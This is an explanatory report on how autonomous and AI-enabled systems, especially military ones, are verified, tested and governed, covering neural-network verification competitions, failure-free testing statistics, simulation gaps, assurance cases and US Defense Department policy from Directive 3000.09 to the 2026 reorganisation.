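Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition that gives them all the same networks, properties and time limits. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Eleven entered in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

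The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its straight-line bounds to tighten them and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are still too loose. It runs much of this work in parallel on a graphics processor. The table shows some of its results.

| Problem | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
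| Small object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers under tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware probably explains part of this improvement, but splitting still matters, because SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

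α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the questions in the main track. That share is weak evidence about networks in general, because researchers pick problems that suit the current tools, and the winning team had proposed seven of the 24 problem sets. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is, since some of the properties for the classifier with 138 million parameters allowed only a single pixel to change.

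The camera movements in the fourth row were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so such a proof offers little protection against a robot arm failing after someone moves its camera to a new position. The traffic-sign result is more worrying, since α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer in 36 of 45 cases. The 45 cases came from only nine choices of image and network, each tested with five sizes of change, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for traffic-sign software.

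Verification tools can have bugs too. The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The only such answer from α,β-CROWN was in a set of questions that its team had designed to expose faulty tools. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about image networks called vision transformers, while the winner reported 123. ACT's result could be an advance, but it gave ten wrong answers on other questions, and the vision transformer set was unlikely to reveal false proofs because its designers had removed images with known counterexamples.

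Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but a clean score in one competition is weaker evidence than a proof that another program can check. Some researchers are developing tools that produce such proofs, and the organisers eventually want to require them.

### From one answer to a moving machine

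A network that controls a machine affects its own next input. To prove that the machine stays safe, engineers use reachability analysis, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) defines as computing every state that a system can reach within a limited time. The analysis starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and calculates limits on the commands that the network could give. It then uses a model of the machine to calculate the next set of states, and repeats the process. If no set includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that period, provided that the model is accurate.

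Loose bounds do more damage here because each step starts from the last one's result. Suppose a boat is following the centre line of a channel. Its distance from the line is $p$ metres, and each second the network orders a correction of $u = -p/2$, which brings the boat halfway back:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p + u = p/2$$

A boat that starts within 1 metre of the line will be within about a millimetre of it after ten seconds. But a tool that stores only separate ranges for $p$ (−1 to 1) and $u$ (−0.5 to 0.5) calculates that the boat could be 1.5 metres away after one second and 58 metres away after ten. The separate ranges do not record that the network steers left when the boat is on the right. Better tools preserve this relation between $p$ and $u$, which takes more computation.

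Researchers have used reachability analysis on a learned controller for emergency braking, one of several examples that Zheng and colleagues cite. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such combinations of a network and the machine it controls. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports that five tools attempted 12 problems that year, and that returning tools ran up to about ten times faster than before. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that CLIPPER, a tool that also relies on splitting, solved more of the 2025 problems than the best previous method that treats time as a series of steps.

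The model has to include everything else that moves. Musau and colleagues used reachability analysis to protect a one-tenth-scale racing car while it was running. They predicted where a rival car could go by assuming it would keep its speed and direction for a short time. If the rival swerves, it can leave the predicted set of positions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Assured Autonomy and ANSR

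DARPA has funded much of this work. Its Assured Autonomy programme, launched in 2017, supported tools for analysing machines with learned components. One of them, NNV, performs reachability analysis and came fifth in the main track of the 2026 competition. Another, VerifAI, searches simulations for failures. Researchers from Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley, applied it to an experimental system that used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centre line. They found several kinds of failure and improved the system by retraining the network to remove some of them. However, this kind of search is a test, and finding no more failures does not prove that none exist.

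A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), aims to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, which are easier to verify. One way to do this is with a behaviour tree, a fixed diagram of which action a machine should try next, in which a neural network fills in only some of the steps. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers can verify properties of such trees, though they do not credit ANSR with the method. Ladner and colleagues list ANSR among the funders of their work on the competition. This is evidence that ANSR supported verification research, but it does not show that any machine became safer as a result.

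### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

The most serious objection to formal verification is that engineers can use it to prove only the properties they can define mathematically. To prove that a driverless car recognises pedestrians correctly, for example, $X$ would have to contain every possible image of a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values. A precise rule for deciding which images belong in it would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. This is the missing-specification problem again, and a faster tool cannot solve it. The current challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include the limited range of properties that engineers can express and the size of the networks.

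Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take one labelled image, $x_0$, and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image $x$ in which no pixel value differs by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition took images with 3,072 pixel values, each of which could change by one shade in either direction. That allows $3^{3072}$ versions of one image, or more than $10^{1465}$, far more than anyone could test. All of these versions would look the same to a person, and a proof about them does not cover the same scene in rain or from another angle.

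Robustness is also different from accuracy. A network that labelled every image "pedestrian" would be perfectly robust, but it would be wrong about every image without a pedestrian. Both vision transformers classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues also give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One of these networks classified 57 per cent of images correctly, and a tool could prove that it would stay correct under small changes for only 35 per cent of images. These are research networks tested on difficult tasks, but the figures are far from one error in a billion.

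One reply is to prove narrower properties that engineers can define. For the object detector, the property was that at least one box it outputs would still identify the same object after any small change to the image. Proving this would rule out a specific kind of attack on that image, but the detector could still miss other pedestrians.

Engineers can also use a second network to describe the possible images. In a competition problem based on aircraft taxiing, this network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining it to the controller produces a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about whether the steering command stayed close to a simple formula, proving that it did in 59 cases and finding a counterexample in the other. The proofs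 apply only to images that the second network can generate, so they do not cover a flooded taxiway if the network never produces one.

Another option is to verify the controller and assume a limit on perception error, such as the 3-metre limit on the delivery vehicle's sensor error. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions and guarantees into a contract for each component. The proof is then manageable because distance and speed have exact definitions. The proof also shows how accurate perception has to be, which gives testers a clear target. However, the accuracy of perception, which is the hardest part of the safety claim, is still assumed and not proved.

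AI could help write the specifications. Zheng and colleagues describe a system called TARGET, in which a language model translates written traffic rules into a structured language. Conventional software checks the result and turns it into driving scenarios for a simulator. An AI system can also write a proof in a formal language. Engineers do not have to trust the AI, because a separate program can check each step and reject any that doesn't follow.

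This could make verification take much less work, but the checker cannot determine whether a specification expresses what people want. For example, an AI could write a valid proof that a boat stops for every swimmer its detector lists, and the proof would still be valid if the detector missed everyone in the water. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat AI-written specifications as candidates that people must check, along with tests and formal tools.

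## How much testing is enough, and how is the evidence combined?

A proof about a steering controller often assumes that perception errors stay within some limit. Engineers have to test that assumption, and the rarer the failure they want to rule out, the more tests they need.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose that an underwater vehicle has the same chance $p$ of failing on every mission, and that one mission doesn't affect the next. The chance that it completes $n$ missions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below $p$, testers need a run so long that a vehicle with a failure probability of $p$ would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

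$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) takes the same rule for road vehicles from the safety standard ISO 21448, with distance in place of missions.

The table applies the rule to four claims. The fatal accident rate for US roads, a little over ten per billion miles, comes from *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024).

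| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 missions | 299 missions |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions | 2,995 missions |
| Has fewer than ten fatal accidents per billion miles | 300 million miles |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years for one machine |

A thousand machines running day and night would need 342 years to support the last claim. Allowing for one failure raises the number of missions needed for the 1 per cent claim from 299 to 473, and testers have to choose that allowance before they start. A team that starts a new count after every failure, without fixing anything, will eventually get its 299 successes. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, it has about an even chance of doing so within 14 attempts.

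Small trials support only weak claims. The new autopilot on the YFQ-42A had flown about 43 times when the drone crashed in April 2026. Even 43 flawless flights would have shown only that the chance of failure was below about 7 per cent per flight.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95 per cent, a classical confidence level, measures how hard it is for an unreliable system to pass the test. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the system is reliable, which also depends on what engineers knew before the test. Suppose that 90 of every 100 designs sent for testing fail on 1 per cent of missions, and the other ten never fail. Four or five of the bad designs will pass a 299-mission test by luck, along with all ten good ones, so about 31 per cent of the designs that pass are bad.

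### When the count no longer applies

The rule treats the test missions as a random sample of future ones. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this requires testers to know how often each situation will occur in service, draw test cases in those proportions, reproduce the real surroundings, and judge correctly whether each test succeeded.

The result may not hold if the weather changes. If 5 per cent of the 299 missions took place in fog, the test included only about 15 foggy missions. Fifteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent in fog. A vehicle that passed a test for a 1 per cent failure rate could therefore fail on about 9 per cent of all its missions on a coast where half of them are foggy.

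*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them, so each update restarts the count of test missions. A navy that runs two test missions a day needs five months to complete 299, so it would never finish if it updated the software every month. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites statistical methods that count some of the old version's test evidence towards the new version, if engineers can justify assuming that the new one is an improvement. The Department of Defense suggests isolating safety-critical code so that changes elsewhere need less retesting.

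An opponent deliberately chooses situations that random sampling is unlikely to produce. For example, the Marines who approached DARPA's robot under a cardboard box chose a disguise that people rarely wear. Enemies look for weaknesses that appear in only one situation in a million, and 299 random missions will almost certainly miss such a weakness.

Poor records can make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a driverless car that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. Their invented log contains 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed four dangers or none. They show mathematically that even an assessor who tries to be cautious with such records may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Better records can be hard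 to get because, when the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, nobody sees whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened.

### Choosing what to test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because tiny changes in their input can alter their output. The department's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes how to learn more from a limited number of tests.

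The department recommends starting with a small part of the system, such as a camera and its detector, and running huge numbers of cheap simulations. Testers set aside the cases that the component is certain to pass or fail, since these would teach them little, and repeat the uncertain ones with more realistic and expensive equipment. If the two sets of results disagree, they look for the flaw in the simulation, correct it and run the large batch again. Then they add more components and repeat the process.

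A trial can combine real and simulated elements. A real survey boat in an empty bay could react to a ferry that exists only in its sensor data, while a real supervisor watches from shore. This tests the boat's handling in real water without risking a collision. Testers can also use a cheap substitute for the machine. The department describes one progression in which autonomy software moves from a simulated aircraft to a small drone, then to a fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to its intended aircraft.

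Software can vary the weather, lighting and sensor noise at random to create scenarios that nobody thought of. It can also search for the boundary at which behaviour changes. Suppose the boat's detector finds swimmers in calm water but misses them in two-metre waves. A program can try one-metre waves, then 0.5 or 1.5 metres depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. Eight simulations locate the boundary to within a centimetre, whereas trying every centimetre would take about 200. With dozens of interacting conditions, the boundary is no longer a single number, and the program needs statistical methods to choose the next simulation.

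This kind of search is good at finding failures but distorts how common they seem. If testers run 100 simulations in fog and 100 in clear air, and see 20 failures in fog and one in clear air, the raw failure rate is 10.5 per cent. But if only 5 per cent of real missions are foggy, these results imply a failure rate of about 2 per cent across real missions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that tests focused on risky driving scenarios still lack sound rules for when to stop and how much risk remains. It also found that neither these tests nor accumulating ordinary miles was always better.

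In adversarial testing, people or software act as an enemy and try to make the system fail. The Department of Defense recommends changing the attacks as testers learn more about the system, and continuing them after it enters service. The results depend on the attackers' skill and time. If a team finds no weakness in a week, an enemy with a year may still find one. The department also warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

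### Internal records and approval by task

A machine can pass a test for the wrong reason. The survey boat, for example, might stop in front of a swimmer because its software mistook a patch of sunlight for a wall. To catch this, testers can record what the system perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached its decision, which the department calls cognitive instrumentation. These records help testers tell a coding error from a faulty sensor or inadequate training data. Recordings from Uber's car in Tempe similarly showed that its software kept relabelling the woman in the road.

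The method has limits with neural networks, because testers can read every internal number and still may not know why the network gave its answer. Testers also need permission to examine the system. The Department of Defense notes in its February guidebook that the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software, which the government can do only if it has bought the rights.

Task-based certification lets a machine do some tasks before others, much as a trainee pilot earns permissions in stages. The boat might first map an empty bay by day, later work at night, and finally enter a harbour with swimmers. Each approval covers a narrower set of conditions, so testers can sample it more thoroughly. But the total evidence needed may not shrink. Supporting a separate 1 per cent claim for each of three tasks takes 897 failure-free missions, unless engineers can show that results from one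 task apply to another.

The department accepts weaker evidence about the AI if a validated runtime monitor can override it, which could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose that the AI heads towards danger on one mission in 1,000, and that the monitor misses one such case in 1,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, both occur on about one mission in a million. Testers can check each figure with about 3,000 trials, while testing the combination directly would take three million missions. But separate trials can't show that the errors are independent, so engineers have to establish that from the design.

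Testing also has to continue after the machine enters service, because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear before then. Teams can plot the failure rate as they fix faults and project when it will be low enough. The department cautions that most of the growth models used for these projections do not account for a change of environment.

### How well simulation predicts real driving

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured how misleading simulation can be. In the study, two systems drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles to avoid. The modular system detected obstacles with lidar and then planned a path, while the end-to-end system used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands.

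Each system drove matching courses in reality and in simulation. The real car also drove with entirely simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where software inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
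|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, a developer who relied on simulation would have approved the system that failed half the time in reality and rejected the one that never failed. On an easier course, neither system failed in any version.

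The numbers are small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, all four failures would still occur in only one of the two about 8 per cent of the time. For the end-to-end system on the same course, the equivalent figure is below 1 per cent, so its mismatch is much harder to attribute to chance.

Perception explains the modular system's result. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both reality and simulation. The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent further than the real one for the same throttle commands, but this affected the outcome less than perception did. The end-to-end network was trained on real camera images, so the simulated ones probably differed from its training data.

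Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly said that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning but not perception, because lighting, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. Mixed reality keeps much of that detail, but it needs a real vehicle in a real place, so nobody can run it millions of times.

Comparing a simulation with live trials can reveal such errors, but only in conditions that the trials covered. The Department of Defense says that existing methods can't validate a simulation for conditions where live data are missing and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. These conditions include complex enemy attacks, which are among the things testers most need to simulate.

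### An assurance case for one boat

Simulations, live trials, proofs and design reviews cover different parts of the problem. An assurance case combines their evidence in a written argument. Its writers break a claim about the system into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one. They should also record the reasons for doubt, which specialists call defeaters.

Suppose the survey boat's designers claim that, by day and in waves below half a metre, the boat will slow to 1 metre per second with its propeller stopped before it reaches a swimmer. At 10 metres per second, the boat needs 115 metres to slow down, so if it detects the swimmer at 150 metres, it has 3.5 seconds to cut the engine. The argument therefore depends on three smaller claims: that the boat detects the swimmer at least 150 metres away, cuts the engine within 3.5 seconds, and then slows down within 115 metres.

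| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports swimmers at least 150 metres away | 3,000 encounters without a miss | Every swimmer wore a bright cap | Repeat the trials with dark caps |
| The engine stops within 3.5 seconds of the report | Code review and timing tests | The computer was doing nothing else during the tests | Repeat the tests with all its software running |
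| The boat slows to 1 metre per second within 115 metres | Measurements at sea | The boat carried no cargo | Measure again with the heaviest load |

A doubt can also undermine the argument without challenging any of the smaller claims. For example, a diver might surface 50 metres ahead, too close for the boat to slow down in time even if the engine stopped at once. The designers would then have to lower the boat's speed where people dive or exclude those areas from the claim.

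### Why the system works

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't justify confidence in a critical system, and that its designers must also understand why it works. After $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, they put the chance of another $n$ failure-free hours at only about 50 per cent. This follows if every failure rate $\lambda$ seemed equally plausible beforehand:

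$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-2\lambda n}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{1/(2n)}{1/n} = \frac{1}{2}$$

By the same calculation, the chance of another $10n$ hours without failure is only one in 11.

Aircraft manufacturers can claim far more than testing alone would support because they also examine the design. They check that the specification satisfies the safety requirements, that the finished software matches the specification, and that anything extra in the software is harmless. Suppose this work makes assessors 95 per cent confident that the software has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say $n$ hours without failure can then support a prediction of about $10n$ more. Even on the least favourable assumption about how the software behaves if it does have faults, the chance of completing those further hours without failure is about 96 per cent.

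Most of that confidence comes from the design work, since the chance was already at least 95 per cent before testing. If assessors had started with 50 per cent confidence, the same hours without failure would guarantee only about 60 per cent. The result therefore depends on how well the initial confidence is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding needed to justify that confidence infeasible at present for learned components, because their internal workings are opaque.

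If the initial confidence is justified, operators can build on it in stages. A fleet might need to run for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing could support that first year. Experience from the first year then helps to justify operation in the second. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to this approach when it is based on tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face more risk, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start.

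One recommendation for systems that use AI is to guard the learned components with simpler ones, as runtime assurance does. However, a self-driving car's guard may itself need AI to perceive other vehicles.

### The Pentagon framework of April 2025

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) focus more on procedure in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They work for the Department of Defense, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. In their framework, the main claim for every system is that it will do its job within a defined scope, throughout its life, without unacceptable risk.

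Developers begin with a plan that lists the smaller claims, the evidence required for each one and the people who will review that evidence. They test the system, correct problems and test again until the reviewers accept the case. After the system enters service, developers monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

A single case is meant to catch risks that separate specialist reviews miss. In one of the framework's examples, security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software and a safety board checks its mechanical parts, but neither considers whether a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues also expect a shared case to speed up deployment, because developers would no longer have to repeat tests and rewrite reports for each office.

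The framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which methods developers must use. A system counts as assured once the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the main claim and accept the case. One programme could require 3,000 encounters with swimmers without a failure and another only 30, and both could follow every step. This flexibility lets the same process cover a planning aid and an armed drone, but it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever sets the criteria. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, want a justified limit on how often the system will fail.

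### Arguing for what the authors already believe

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard-analysis method STPA, criticised safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She urged engineers to look instead for ways a system could be unsafe. One example of the danger is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

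As one remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby, who defend assurance cases, propose that independent critics argue against a case. The critics need access to the software, test records and simulator, and time to use them. For similar reasons, the Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulations, which keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Hiring critics from outside the developer's organization is not enough if they share the designers' assumptions.

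Authors can also record counter-evidence in the case itself. The department advises them to list possible defeaters and the answer to each. A reader of the survey boat's case could then see that the first trials included no dark caps and judge whether the later trials were enough. Authors may choose doubts that are easy to answer, so this works better if outsiders can add to the list.

Expressing confidence as a number can show that evidence is weak, even when the test report is long. Suppose that a boat would pass a test 95 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. If we were 50 per cent confident that the boat was safe before the test, a pass would raise our confidence to only 51 per cent.

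Assessors who express confidence in numbers can also calculate how doubts accumulate. If a case depends on three claims and they are 95 per cent confident in each, their confidence in all three could be as low as 85 per cent. With 20 such claims, it would be about 36 per cent if the doubts were unrelated, and could be zero in the worst case. The figures still rest partly on judgement, and an author who is convinced that the system is safe can write 99 per cent instead of 95. But reviewers can change the figures to see how much the conclusion depends on them.

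## What have armed forces required, and what has changed in practice?

Like the assurance framework of April 2025, most military rules on autonomy do not specify how much risk is acceptable. US policy states who must review an autonomous weapon and what kinds of test it needs, but does not set a maximum failure rate. Much therefore depends on the officials who apply the rules. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders reorganised their work on autonomy to speed it up, while a Senate committee tried to turn much of the existing policy into law.

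### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The stated aim of the 2012 text is to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects the operators did not intend to hit. The causes it lists include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Designers must build a weapon that completes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or requests further instructions. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent, and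 test it again if new software or learning changes its behaviour.

The directive is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but do not have to control it manually. For example, a ship's captain could check that an area contains no civilian vessels, set a two-hour limit and launch a drone that finds and attacks enemy boats without anyone approving each target.

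The word "appropriate" lets the same rule cover very different weapons. An officer choosing one building to bomb may have an hour to consider it, but a crew facing 30 missiles in a minute has two seconds for each. Requiring approval of every target would suit the first case but could be fatal in the second. However, the directive gives no test for deciding when the level of judgement is too low. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 did approve the shot, but could barely check the information the system gave them. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand.

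New autonomous weapons normally go through two reviews by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before armed forces use the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

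The directive exempts many weapons from this panel's review. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and the 2023 revision added those that defend uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Air defences like Patriot can qualify for the exemption, even though they have caused some of the best-documented accidents with automated weapons.

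Officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". The directive leaves officials to judge what counts as urgent.

### From principles to a test manual

In 2019 Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, wrote *AI Safety: An Action Plan for the Navy*, which treated AI safety as a subject that needed its own Navy plan. The paper was outside advice, and the Navy did not have to follow it.

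The department adopted five principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to office software as well as weapons. The most concrete is "governable", which includes being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. When a drone boat capsized a towboat in June 2025, the towboat's captain could not disengage or switch off the drone boat. The principles do not specify how quickly a person must be able to stop a machine, or how often the stop command may fail.

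The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, set more detailed requirements. It covers operational testing, in which military testers judge whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire testing, which examines how well the system survives attack and how lethal it is.

| Who | What the manual requires | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
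| Programme manager | Give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications; decide what will trigger new tests after the system enters service | Which changes are large enough to trigger them |
| Operational test agency | Test with data not used in training; assess whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour | How much data is enough |
| Live-fire testers | Include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the AI | How skilled the attackers are and how long they have |
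| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approve any departure from the manual for systems on the office's oversight list | Which departures to allow |

One of the strongest requirements is to test the model on data that its developers never see. The test data must share no examples with the data used to build the model, and must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Such a test could expose a fault like that of the Air Force targeting program that did badly on images from a different sensor, but only if the testers think to include that kind of unfamiliar case.

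The manual requires testing of the complete system, but testing the AI model by itself is optional. It lists measures such as accuracy without setting a minimum for any of them. This is sensible because the manual covers everything from maintenance software to missiles, and no single minimum would suit them all. Each programme therefore has to set and justify its own.

A larger gap is that the manual excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The AI that flew the X-62A learned this way. The department says it will add both kinds of AI when test procedures mature. The manual does include an instruction to plan for hallucinations, even though these are a typical fault of the language models it excludes. Until the department extends the manual, the most detailed rules apply to the kinds of AI that testers already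 understand best.

### What Congress and the public can check

There is little public evidence of whether officials follow these rules, partly because the main reports go to committees of Congress. Basumallik and colleagues describe how lawmakers have gradually required more reporting. The defence act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

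The department would not have to send a second notice if it said a waiver would last six months and then kept it for three years. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the yearly reports might not mention the extension either, and suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

The 2026 act also requires a standard way of assessing the department's AI models. Congress set no performance thresholds, and assessments are compulsory only for "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Counting users is a convenient way to limit the work, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a system could do. Software that steers a swarm of armed drones for 40 operators might not qualify, while a scheduling assistant with 5,000 users would.

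Even simple deadlines can be hard for outsiders to check. The act told the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had done so. The department may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require an announcement.

Trials offer some indirect evidence of what happens in practice. In the June 2025 towing accident, the Navy had put people next to drone boats that lacked basic controls. But those boats were not selecting targets, and the accident does not show that anyone broke the rules on autonomous weapons. The X-62A flights show that military testers can apply strict controls when they choose to. Neither case shows how often officials have rejected a weapon, delayed it or waived its review.

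### The 2026 reorganisation

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with the 2026 defence act, which requires the department to weigh the benefit of reducing risk against the drawbacks of slowing development when it sets security requirements for AI contractors. Hegseth seems to have decided in favour of speed before the department has made that comparison.

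President Trump's order of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the department 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change its buying procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced AI models quickly and from several suppliers. The first compulsory assessments of major AI systems under the 2026 act are not due until January 2028, so new models could be in use for about 15 months before then.

The order also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year afterwards. One stated purpose was "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. Whether the department met the deadline is unconfirmed. The yearly reviews could close gaps, such as the lack of rules for language models, but they could also widen the exemptions.

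Hegseth also created a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to deal with a buying system that has fallen behind the technology.

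The command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. Officials are to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and propose a commander by 7 January 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one. The milestones that Vincent lists cover careers, legal powers and the commander, but not testing or safety. A short memo about setting up a headquarters might reasonably omit these. However, a command responsible for the whole force's drones could spread either good test practice or a faulty update across the force.

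The office that checks operational testing has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress decides the final amount.

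The cut would reduce the office's independent scrutiny of test plans and results, but testing would continue because the armed services run most operational tests themselves. If the office's budget fell to a third and the number of AI programmes doubled, it would have a sixth as much to spend on each programme. Its director would still decide which major programmes may depart from Manual 5000.101.

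### The Senate text and the 2027 act

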